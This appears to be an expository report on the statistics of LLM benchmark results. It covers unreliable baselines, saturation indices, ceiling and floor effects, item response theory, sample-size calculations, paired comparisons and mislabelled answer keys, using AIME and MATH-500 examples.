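# Benchmark difficulty and saturation in tests of LLM alignment and reasoning methods

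## What a benchmark gain is, and what it means for a benchmark to be saturated

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to rank large language models (LLMs) and to test methods, which are changes to how a model is trained or run. A paper that proposes a method usually reports how many points the method added to a model's score on a few well-known benchmarks. How informative such a gain is depends on how hard the benchmark is for that model, how many tasks it contains, and whether those tasks appeared in the model's training data.

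Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, reran many published methods under common conditions. One was LIMR, a recipe for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). They tested it with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. LIMR raised the model's score from 20.7 to 30.7 percent on the 2024 problems, but on the 2025 problems the score fell from 8.7 to 7.8 percent.

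Chance could explain this. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points and the 2024 gain amounts to three problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores on tests this small vary widely between runs that differ only in the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices of words. They averaged over repeated runs, which reduces this noise, but the 2024 gain still does not reach p < 0.01, the weakest level of significance marked in their results table.

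Memorisation is another possible explanation. Alibaba released the Qwen2.5 models in September 2024, months after the 2024 problems became public and before the 2025 contest took place. Contamination (the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data) would produce this pattern if reinforcement learning mainly made the model more reliable at recalling answers it had already seen. *Reasoning or Memorization*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, gives this explanation some support. It reports that large gains from reinforcement learning with little or no outside supervision, including some from random or wrong rewards, appear mostly in Qwen2.5 models on benchmarks such as AIME and seldom in models such as Meta's Llama.

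The 2025 problems may instead be harder. Before LIMR training, the model scored 20.7 percent on the 2024 problems and 8.7 percent on the 2025 problems, but that gap would also be expected if it had memorised some of the 2024 problems. LUFFY-Zero, a different training method, raised the same starting model's score on the 2025 problems from 8.7 to 23.3 percent, so that test can show a gain from this model, at least if the gain is large.

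Finally, LIMR may have taught the model habits that do help with older contest problems but with little else. Similarly, if researchers keep whichever version of a method scores best on the 2024 problems, they fit the method to those thirty problems, even if none of them leaked. The two pairs of scores are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

### The methods and the benchmarks

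In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each final answer against the known one or runs the code the model wrote. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. RLVR needs problems whose answers a program can check, so much of the work uses mathematics and code. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on reasoning traces, a stronger model writes long worked solutions, and a smaller model learns to reproduce them word by word.

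Repeated sampling with a vote uses more computation on each question without changing the model's weights. The model answers the same question, say, 64 times, and the most common final answer becomes its answer. Debate usually doesn't change the weights either. Several copies of a model, or several different models, answer a question, read one another's arguments and reply until they agree or a judge picks a side. Alignment researchers also study debate as a way for a person or a weaker model to supervise a stronger one.

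In preference training, people or another model compare pairs of answers to the same request, and training shifts the assistant toward the kind of answer they preferred. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form. Safety training uses much the same methods with different examples. It aims to make the model refuse harmful requests, even when users try to persuade it to comply, ideally without refusing harmless ones.

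Studies of LLM alignment and reasoning methods repeatedly use the same few benchmarks. Most have answers that a program can check. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval instead use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school arithmetic word problems | Final number |
| MATH-500 | 500 high-school competition problems, a subset of the older MATH benchmark | Final answer |
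| AIME | The 30 problems of each year's contest | A whole number from 0 to 999 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, hard to answer by web search | Multiple choice |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Questions from specialists in many academic fields | Short answer or multiple choice |
| FrontierMath | Several hundred mostly unpublished problems, from advanced undergraduate to research level | An answer that a program can check |
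| ARC-AGI | In its first two versions, coloured-grid puzzles whose rule the solver must infer from a few examples | Exact match of the output grid |
| MT-Bench | 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up | An LLM judge's mark out of 10 |
| AlpacaEval | 805 everyday instructions | How often an LLM judge prefers the answer to a reference model's |

### Gains and baselines

A gain is a difference between two scores:

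gain = (score of the model with the method) − (score of the same model without it)

The score without the method is the baseline. For reasoning benchmarks, the scores with and without the method are usually Pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt, averaged over several runs.

A benchmark gain depends on the baseline score as much as on the new method's score, but researchers tend to take less care over the baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for LLMs. They found that most of the papers reported a score for the model before this training that was well below the score in Alibaba's own releases or in standardised evaluations, so the size of the improvement was unclear. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below a properly measured baseline.

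Careful researchers can also get a baseline wrong, or at least report two different ones for the same model. In one version of their results table, Hochlehnert and colleagues give the base model Qwen2.5-7B a score of 3.3 percent on AIME 2024, and in the October 2025 revision they give it 8.0 percent. With SimpleRL-Zoo, a reinforcement-learning recipe, the model scores 14.0 percent in both versions. The change in baseline alone therefore reduced the gain from 10.7 points to 6.0.

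The baseline has to be the same model tested under the same conditions. These include the prompt, the limit on answer length, the amount of randomness in the model's choice of words, and the harness, which is the software that presents the tasks and extracts the answers. None of these is part of the method, but each can change the score. If a paper runs its trained model with a well-chosen prompt and copies the baseline score from somewhere else, the gain it reports includes the effect of the prompt as well as the training.

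### Saturation, and what a benchmark can separate

Even a fair comparison is uninformative if the benchmark lacks discriminative power, which is the ability to separate two models, or the same model with and without a method, by more than the benchmark's measurement noise. Too few tasks, or tasks of the wrong difficulty, weaken discriminative power.

A ceiling effect occurs when models solve nearly every item, so their scores understate the real differences between them. A model that starts at 98 percent can gain at most two points, however good the method. A floor effect occurs when models solve almost no items, which hides differences in the same way. SimpleRL-Zoo raised the very small Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.0 to 0.3 percent on both years of AIME. Judged by AIME alone, the training appeared to do nothing, but on the easier MATH-500 it raised the same model from 3.3 to 12.0 percent.

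Saturation is a related idea, but it concerns the strongest models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer separate the top models statistically and are near the benchmark's ceiling, which the paper estimates from the best result so far. If the top models are inseparable but still well below the ceiling, the paper calls the benchmark stagnant. A stagnant benchmark may be noisy or faulty. Higher scores may also require a kind of model that does not yet exist, in which case the benchmark can become informative again when one arrives.

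*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) defines saturation differently, counting a benchmark as saturated once any model reaches 80 percent on it. By that rule, 27 of the 52 benchmarks it examined were saturated. The rule is easier to apply because it needs only one score and no estimate of noise, but it doesn't measure whether a benchmark can still separate models. If the five best models scored 81, 85, 89, 93 and 97 percent on a large test, the benchmark would be saturated by the 80 percent rule but would still rank those models well. The definition based on separation is more useful for judging methods, so this report uses it from here on.

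Saturation need not be a defect. Akhtar and colleagues stress that if a benchmark is a valid measure of a clearly defined ability, convergence near the top may mean that models have mastered the task. But scores can also converge there because models have seen the answers, or because the test is too coarse to pick up the differences that remain. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence beyond the leaderboard.

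Whether a benchmark separates the best models from one another is a different question from whether it separates a given model with a method from the same model without it, though the two are often confused. A benchmark on which the best models all score 98 percent may still be useful for testing methods.

MATH-500 is nearly saturated for the best models but can still measure gains in weaker ones. The five best models in Akhtar and colleagues' data score between 98.2 and 99.2 percent on it, and its score on their saturation index, which runs from 0 to 1, is 0.92. The benchmark is therefore a poor way to choose between those five. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 64.3 percent, which left it plenty of room to improve. LIMR, which did not improve that model on AIME 2025, raised its MATH-500 score to 76.5 percent, a difference of about 60 problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues put the probability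 of a gap that large arising by chance below one in a thousand.

A benchmark can also separate strong models from weak ones and still be unable to test a method on a particular model. On AIME 2024, the 32-billion-parameter models in the same study scored from 8 percent to 77 percent, but Qwen2.5-1.5B scored near zero with and without SimpleRL-Zoo. Whether a benchmark can test a method therefore depends on both the benchmark and the model. For a developer whose baseline is already one of the best models in the world, whether a benchmark can test a method is nearly the same question as whether it can separate the best models, and MATH-500 can do neither.

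A difference on MATH-500 between a model with a method and its baseline shows only that the method changed the score. Akhtar and colleagues list contamination as a known problem of this benchmark, and the model in the example belongs to the family that Wu and colleagues single out. The 12-point gain is almost certainly not luck, but part of it could come from better recall.

### Three senses of transfer

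A natural check on a method's gain is whether it transfers, meaning that it reappears on a benchmark other than the one on which the method's inventors first showed it. Transfer can mean three things, and a method can achieve one without the others.

The weakest kind of transfer is to fresh items of equal difficulty, meaning similar problems written or generated after the model's training data was collected. This is good evidence that the gain did not come from memorised answers or from tuning to particular problems, but it does not show whether the method helps with harder ones. Showing that requires transfer to harder items of the same kind, such as from MATH-500 to AIME or from AIME to FrontierMath. The third kind is transfer to a different type of task, such as from contest mathematics to chemistry questions, or from following instructions to refusing dangerous ones. A method could transfer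 to easy chemistry questions and still fail on harder mathematics, so success at the third kind does not imply success at the second.

For a method to generalise, its gain has to reappear on a new test, but the score itself may fall. OpenThinker, a model trained by SFT on reasoning traces, scored 30.5 percent on AIME 2024 and 26.0 percent on AIME 2025. The baseline, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also fell, from 12.3 to 7.3 percent, so the gain was 18.2 points on the 2024 test and 18.7 on the 2025 test.

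Reports that a model's score dropped on a new benchmark are therefore weak evidence about methods unless they also report how much the baseline dropped. The cause of the drop is also unclear. Deveci and Ataman note that scores often fall on a new, more challenging benchmark, and that this could be due to its difficulty or to contamination of the older benchmarks.

The step from AIME 2024 to AIME 2025 has this ambiguity because the 2025 problems were fresh for the Qwen2.5 models and, according to Hochlehnert and colleagues, also more challenging. A gain that survives the step, as OpenThinker's did, has transferred to problems that are both fresh and harder. But if a gain disappears, as LIMR's did, we can't tell whether the freshness of the problems or their difficulty was responsible.

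## Why tests that are too easy or too hard hide differences between methods

Ceiling and floor effects can hide a real gain almost completely. In their theory of human exams, psychometricians worked out how quickly score differences shrink near either extreme, and the theory applies to language models with some reservations.

### What one item reveals

In item response theory, each test-taker has an ability, θ, and each item has a difficulty, b. The chance p of a correct answer is a logistic function (an S-shaped curve) of ability minus difficulty:

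p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When ability θ equals difficulty b, the chance p of a correct answer is one half. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. The log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), equal a(θ − b). A method that raises a model's ability therefore adds the same amount to its log-odds on every item with the same discrimination, easy or hard.

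Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted this curve to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. They measure the value of an item by its Fisher information, which is higher the more precisely an answer pins down the model's ability:

information = a² × p(1 − p)

The product p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a model solves an item, peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. It is 0.0475 when p is 95 percent and 0.0196 when p is 2 percent. If items have equal discrimination, one that a model solves half the time gives about as much information as five that it solves 95 percent of the time, or thirteen that it solves 2 percent of the time.

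Differences between methods are harder to detect near the ceiling or the floor, even though scores there are less noisy. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the noise in an answer shrinks in proportion to the square root of p(1 − p), while the change in expected score from a given small change in ability shrinks faster, in proportion to p(1 − p) itself.

### The same method on three tests

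Suppose a method adds 0.5 to the log-odds of success on every item, and suppose the baseline scores 2 percent on one test, 50 percent on another and 95 percent on a third. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of items a comparison needs. If the model with the method and the baseline each answer a separate set of items once, the formula reduces to

items per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

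Here p₁ is the baseline score, p₂ is the score with the method, and an arm is one of the two versions of the model. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets a 5 percent risk of declaring a gain or loss when there is none, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain if it is real (the test's power).

| Baseline | With the method | Gain in points | Share of errors removed | Items needed per arm |
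|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.3% | 1.3 | 1.3% | about 2,550 |
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 | 24.5% | about 250 |
| 95% | 96.9% | 1.9 | 38.1% | about 1,670 |

The method has the same effect on the model in every row, but the hardest test needs ten times as many items as the middle one to detect it. A 500-item test such as MATH-500 would detect this gain only about one time in three if the model starts at 95 percent. The 30-problem AIME would detect it about one time in six, even if the model starts at 50 percent.

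Guessing makes differences between methods even harder to detect on a test that is too hard. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model that knows nothing scores about 25 percent, and its lucky guesses add noise. If the model in the first row guessed whenever it did not know the answer, the test would need about 35,000 items per arm.

Scores on tests of harmful behaviour are often near one end of the scale because released models seldom misbehave on these tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that responds unsafely to 1 percent of prompts and a safety method that halves this rate. Detecting the improvement with 80 percent power takes about 4,670 prompts per arm. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, has 22.6 percent power to detect it.

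A test can also hide differences between methods when the baseline score is 50 percent. Suppose the model solves half the items 98 percent of the time and the other half 2 percent of the time. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds of every item raises the average only from 50 to 51 percent, because no item is near the steep part of its curve. How well a test detects differences depends on how many items are of middling difficulty for the model being tested, and you can't tell that from the average score.

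*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that the great majority of items in AIR-Bench 2024, SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio provide little information about a model of median ability, and a small minority provide most of the information. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that the number of items providing almost no information was highest for the weakest and strongest models, although much of that effect disappears when the calculation accounts for uncertainty about each item's difficulty.

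A saturated benchmark can still contain some informative items. Hofmann and colleagues followed OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, through the last 30 percent of its training. Its accuracy on 500 random items from HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, had stopped rising. When they instead chose items close to the model's current level and estimated its ability, θ, from the answers, the estimate kept rising until the end of training. But all items that none of the 102 models solved receive the same maximum difficulty, so the fitted curves can't rank models better than those 102.

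### How far to trust the theory

The standard form of item response theory assumes a single ability, θ. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that this implies a model with higher θ has a better chance on every item. A method that mainly teaches geometry would break this assumption, and could show a larger gain on a hard test full of geometry than on an easy test without any.

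Researchers also disagree about how well the item parameters can be estimated. Madaan and colleagues (2024) wrote of a "false promise" because shortened benchmarks built with item response theory gave noisier results than ordinary ones. Hofmann and colleagues confirm this for earlier methods but find that the noise drops well below that of ordinary accuracy when items are chosen adaptively for each model. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, doubts that a few answers can establish a question's properties, because a model's answer to the same question often changes between attempts. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) finds that an item's estimated discrimination in one language barely predicts its discrimination in another, with an average correlation of about 0.10 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

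These objections apply to attempts to select good items one by one. They weaken the argument about ceilings and floors much less, because it needs only a curve that flattens at both ends. The assumption that a method adds the same 0.5 everywhere is weaker, so the table should be taken to illustrate the effect of difficulty when nothing else differs.

How well items separate models depends on more than their difficulty. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that the mathematics subjects in MMLU were hard for the models it analysed and separated them poorly. *Signal and Noise* (2025) studied 30 benchmarks using 375 open models and found that benchmarks with a better signal-to-noise ratio were more reliable for making decisions from small experiments. Dropping noisy subtasks made the results more reliable, so a shorter test can be better.

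### Standard errors and repeated runs

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between that score and the one the model would get on an endless supply of similar items. For n items answered once each, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

On a 30-problem test, a model that scores 50 percent has a standard error of 9.1 points, or almost three problems. The 95 percent confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side, runs from about 32 to 68 percent. With 500 problems, the standard error is 2.2 points.

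Part of this noise comes from the model, which may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. The rest comes from the choice of problems, since another thirty of the same kind would have been easier or harder for the model. Averaging over many runs reduces only the first part. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100 percent across questions. Averaging two runs then removes a third of the variance (the square of the standard error) and averaging four removes half, but no number of runs can remove more than two-thirds. On thirty such problems, adding runs would lower the standard error from 9.1 points toward a limit of 5.3.

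The run-to-run swings that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured are noise of the first kind, and error bars computed from repeated runs alone capture only that kind. Those error bars would be enough if researchers cared only about those thirty problems. Wang gives two examples where only the specific questions matter, a driving test with published questions and famous open problems in mathematics. But a claim that a method improves reasoning is also about other problems, so the error bars must also account for the chance involved in selecting the test problems.

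Turning off the randomness in the model's answers doesn't help much. Miller shows that for true-or-false questions, if the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1, always taking the likelier answer triples the variance that repeated runs can't remove. Related questions also make scores less certain. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one that treats the questions as independent.

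### Comparing two versions on the same items

So far each version of the model has answered its own items. Normally both answer the same ones, and researchers can then compare them item by item. The variance of the difference becomes

variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

and the covariance is large when both versions find the same items easy and the same items hard. In the split test described earlier, half of it very easy and half very hard, an unpaired comparison needs about 38,000 items per arm to detect the one-point gain. A paired comparison needs about 3,100, because the difference between easy and hard items cancels. If every item were equally hard for the model, as in the table, there would be nothing to cancel and pairing would save nothing.

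Pairing usually helps substantially on real benchmarks. From more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang derives the rule of thumb that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. Without pairing it would be √2 times as large, so pairing reduces the error as much as doubling the number of items would. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the smallest difference that can be established between two typical models is about 11 points without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over many answers. Averaging helps this much because, in paired comparisons, the noise in the answers is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions.

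Miller also recommends pairing. In his worked example, he assumes that two models' scores across questions correlate at 0.5 and calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. The answer should be about 730, because his assumptions give a variance of 1/12, not the 1/9 he uses. That figure assumes no randomness in the models' answers. If each model instead gives one random answer per question, with the answer noise of his evenly spread case, the requirement rises to about 3,600. Averaging ten answers per question lowers it to about 1,000.

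When two systems answer each item once and are scored right or wrong, only the items on which they disagree provide evidence about which is better. *PolyRoute* (2026), a 322-item benchmark for sorting requests in twelve languages, gives the smallest difference that a paired test can detect at the stricter 1 percent level with 80 percent power as roughly 3.42 × √(d/n), where d is the share of items on which the systems disagree and n is the number of items. Its five best systems disagree on 3.6 percent of items on average, which makes the smallest detectable difference 3.6 points. At that rate of disagreement, two systems would differ by 3.6 points only if one won every disagreement, and the largest gap among the five is 2.8 points.

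On a single run of a 30-problem test, a method must solve at least six more problems than the baseline, a gain of 20 percentage points, for the difference to be significant at the 5 percent level. If the method makes no real difference, each problem that only one of them solves is equally likely to favor either. The probability that six such problems all favor the same one is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1 percent, and for five problems it is 6.3 percent. A gain of six is enough only if the method also solves every problem that the baseline solved.

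One defence of very small tests is that nobody solves a sufficiently hard problem by luck. Wang accepts this for something like an important open problem, where a single success would be convincing. But both versions will most likely fail such a test, and researchers will then learn nothing about the method. Once models begin to solve some of the items, the results are as noisy as usual and the test needs the usual number of items.

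### Normal approximations on small tests

Most of these formulas assume that the random error in an average score follows a bell curve. The central limit theorem justifies this when there are many independent items, but researchers disagree about how many are needed. Miller accepts the approximation for any benchmark with a large number of questions, and Wang accepts it above about 100. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against it below a few hundred. In their simulated tests, where the true accuracy was known, 95 percent confidence intervals contained it 92.5 percent of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer.

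The usual standard error fails most clearly when a model gets every problem right or every problem wrong. A model that solves all 30 problems has an estimated standard error of zero, so its interval runs from 100 percent to 100 percent, which wrongly implies that its true accuracy is certain. The Wilson score interval avoids this by including the true accuracies that are compatible with the result, given the noise each would produce. For 30 out of 30, it runs from 88.6 to 100 percent. Bowyer and colleagues recommend it, or a simple Bayesian interval, for single scores. For paired comparisons on small tests, they found only Bayesian methods reliable.

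Other simulations give mostly similar results for single scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scoring. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found the Wilson interval much more accurate than the normal approximation, though the Wilson interval's coverage fell to 89 percent with 11 items and a true accuracy of 95 percent.

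Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation is fine when its assumptions hold, but they argue that nobody can say in advance how many items are enough, and that the alternatives are as easy to compute and no worse on large tests. That seems right, and it is reason enough to use the alternatives on a test the size of AIME. At 100 items the choice matters less, since the normal approximation's intervals were only about a tenth too narrow in their simulation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60 percent too small, which would be a much larger error. A better interval also doesn't make up for the small number of problems in a test of thirty.

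### Wrong answer keys

Every calculation so far has assumed the answer key is right. Suppose it is wrong for 30 of a test's 1,000 items. A model that gave the true answer to every item would score 97 percent, and any model that scores higher must have given some of the same wrong answers as the key.

A model that scores 95 percent on a 1,000-item test has 50 marked errors. If the answer key is wrong on 30 items and the model never matches those wrong answers, 30 of the marked errors come from the key and 20 from the model. A second model that scores 97 percent may have got those 20 items right. It may also be no better than the first on the 970 sound items and have matched the wrong key on 20 of the other 30, perhaps because it had memorised the key or makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote it. Both cases produce the same score, so much of the difference between 95 and 97 percent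 may come from errors in the key. A larger test with the same share of wrong answers in its key would have the same problem.

The same bad labels do little harm when scores are in the middle of the range. If a method has no effect on the bad items, those items shrink its measured gain by 3 percent, from 12.2 points to 11.9. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on a Tamil phone call has finished, estimates that about 97.1 percent of its labels are correct. Its best model scores 86.1 percent, so label errors don't yet limit the score.

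*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) argues that when the leading systems score within a point of one another on a task, wrong labels begin to determine their ranking. The task it studies is picking the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. Experts corrected the labels of 211 items. On 190 of these, GPT-5.5's answer had been marked wrong but was right under the new labels, and on 5 it went from right to wrong.

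Making a test harder can make this problem worse. Hard tests are often built from items that existing models fail, and models fail mislabelled items more often than correctly labelled ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images drawn partly from ImageNet. On the ImageNet portion, about half of the best model's errors were on images for which the answer key had no correct label. Accepting corrected labels alongside the originals raised that model's score from 62.5 to 70.5 percent. The ranking of models changed less than their scores, which is somewhat reassuring for comparisons between them.

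Wrong answer keys can also hide real weaknesses, because developers may blame bad labels for models' last few errors on a benchmark. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove label errors and ambiguity. The best models still failed on some simple tasks, including elementary-school word problems. Item response theory can help find bad labels, since strong models fail a mislabelled item about as often as weak ones, or more often. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used this method and found that some bad labels in newer benchmarks had been copied from older ones.

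### Percentage points, errors removed and log-odds

A method's gain is often smaller on a harder test, but this can depend on the units used to measure it. Suppose a method raises a model's score from 60 to 70 percent on an older benchmark and from 5 to 10 percent on a harder one. The gain on the harder benchmark is smaller in percentage points (5 versus 10) and as a share of errors removed (about 5 percent versus 25 percent), but larger in log-odds (0.75 versus 0.44). With correct arithmetic, one researcher could therefore report that most of the gain failed to transfer, and another that the method works better on hard problems.

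When a test is easy, a method can look most effective by the share of errors it removes, even though its effect is hard to detect. In the table, the method removes 38 percent of the errors of the model that starts at 95 percent but only 1.3 percent for the model that starts at 2 percent.

*Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) compares a gain from 17 to 62 percent on the easy tier of a benchmark with a gain from 57 to 66 percent on real examples. The benchmark gain was larger on every scale, but the share of it that did not carry over to the real examples depended on the scale. That share was 78.5 percent when measured in percentage points, 80.3 percent in log-odds and 60.0 percent by the share of errors removed.

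One argument for using log-odds is that, under item response theory, an improvement in ability changes them by the same amount on easy and hard items. Another is that *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a study of image classifiers, found that models' accuracies on two test sets lie closer to a straight line in log-odds, or on the similar probit scale, than in percentage points. However, *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) obtained an almost equally good fit with two straight segments in ordinary accuracy, and suggests that the probit scale's success may be a coincidence.

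Log-odds can also mislead because researchers usually compute them from the overall score. In the split test, every item gained 0.5 in log-odds, but the average score rose from 50 to 51 percent, a log-odds gain of only 0.04. Two benchmarks with the same average can therefore show different log-odds gains for the same method. In addition, the theory predicts equal effects only for items of equal discrimination, and the hard mathematics subjects in MMLU had unusually low discrimination.

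Psychologists have dealt with the same problem in memory research. *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep* repeats a warning by Loftus and by Wagenmakers and colleagues that changing the scale can remove or create a difference in size between two effects that go in the same direction. Some comparisons hold on any scale that keeps scores in order. A gain from 60 to 70 percent is larger than one from 62 to 66 percent on any such scale, because the first range contains the second. The direction of a change also stays the same, so LIMR's score would still rise on AIME 2024 and fall on AIME 2025.

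## Which benchmarks still tell models apart

Whether a benchmark is too easy or too hard depends on the models being tested, so the list of useful benchmarks keeps changing. Akhtar and colleagues surveyed 60 text benchmarks to find out how many can still separate the best models, and which features are associated with staying useful longer.

The study began with 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other large developers published about their models between January 2022 and November 2025. These reports used 190 benchmarks. The study kept the text-only ones that appeared in at least five reports, had a clear scoring procedure and had recent scores for several models. It then added benchmarks from highly cited papers and from searches for missing kinds, such as multilingual tests. Twenty-three researchers annotated the benchmarks, and the analysis covers 14 properties,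 including age, size, who wrote the items, the form of the answers and whether the test set is public. The selection favours well-known benchmarks, as the paper acknowledges, so its percentages don't describe benchmarks in general.

### The saturation index

The survey measures saturation with an index, S, that runs from 0 to 1:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n^0.5)

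Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, written as fractions, and n is the number of items. R is the gap between the two scores divided by its standard error. S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

The formula uses n^0.5 where the standard error of a difference normally has n. Akhtar and colleagues take the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the full n, the largest tests would have tiny standard errors and tend to look unsaturated. But the square root is a drastic correction, because it treats a test of 1,000 items as if it had about 32.

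Suppose the best model scores 95 percent on 1,000 items and the fifth scores 93 percent. The formula gives a standard error of 6.0 points, so R is 0.34 and S is 0.89, which counts as high saturation. If n is instead the full 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.1 points, R is 1.9 and S is 0.03, which counts as low saturation.

The same thing happens with real benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues work through five cases, and the last column below shows each one recalculated with the full number of items. LiveBench is a mixed test whose questions change regularly, LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and TruthfulQA contains questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

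| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth model | S as published | S with the full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

The benchmarks stay in much the same order, but LiveCodeBench moves from highly saturated to hardly saturated at all. In the paper's own check on all 60 benchmarks, changing the exponent from 0.5 to 1 or to 0 also leaves the ranking largely intact (rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.88), but only 18 percent of benchmarks stay in the same saturation band with an exponent of 1, and 23 percent with an exponent of 0. The index is therefore reasonable for comparing how saturated benchmarks are, but poor for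 counting how many are saturated.

Using the full n would not fix the bands, because the best of five equally good models would probably still outscore the fifth by chance. If the models answered independently, this gap would average about 1.6 standard errors. An R of that size gives an S of about 0.07, so a benchmark that could not separate the models would typically land in the low band. The bands give sensible results only with a reduced n, but no statistical argument shows that 0.5 is the right exponent.

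The index also doesn't measure whether scores are near a ceiling, although the paper's definition of saturation requires it. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as their estimate of the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index of the five examples, but its leading models scored only about 79 percent, which the paper describes as stagnation. A count of benchmarks with a high index therefore includes both saturated and stagnant ones.

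The standard-error formula suits scores that are averages of right and wrong answers. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) also applies the index to seven writing benchmarks, but Akhtar and colleagues warn that judges' scores and ratings calculated from head-to-head contests need their own estimates of noise.

### What the survey found

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Among benchmarks released within the previous two years, 42.9 percent were saturated by this measure, compared with 54.5 percent of those more than five years old. Larger tests and tests written by experts were less saturated. Private test sets and open-ended answers made no detectable difference to saturation.

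The age trend is weak on its own. The average index was 0.51 for the youngest benchmarks, 0.52 for the middle group and 0.60 for the oldest, and according to the paper this trend is not statistically significant. If the three groups were about the same size, the difference between 42.9 and 54.5 percent would amount to two or three benchmarks. However, age is one of the two most consistent predictors in a regression that considers the properties together. That regression fits very closely (R² = 0.88), but a close fit is easy to get with 60 benchmarks and many properties, and the fit would probably be worse on new benchmarks.

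The other consistent predictor is the number of items, though this finding follows partly from how the index is calculated. If the best model scores 95 percent and the fifth 93 percent, S is 0.97 on a test of 100 items and 0.70 on a test of 10,000. Larger tests measure small gaps more precisely, so the advice to build them is sound. But the survey can't show that larger tests stay useful for longer, because S would be lower for them even if models' scores converged just as quickly.

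The survey compared only four benchmarks with private test sets against 56 with public ones. Even if all 29 saturated benchmarks had been among the public ones, an exact test would give p = 0.11, so comparing counts could not have detected even complete protection against saturation. In slides for their conference talk, Akhtar and colleagues say that private test sets have "no protective effect", but the data show only that the survey found no difference. Privacy helps mainly against memorised answers, and a private test will still saturate once models can do the task.

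The comparison of answer formats is better balanced, with 28 closed-ended benchmarks and 31 open-ended ones of similar age. It suggests that replacing multiple choice with free answers does not by itself keep a benchmark useful, though a sample this small could miss a moderate benefit. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average, which Akhtar and colleagues think explains most of the difference.

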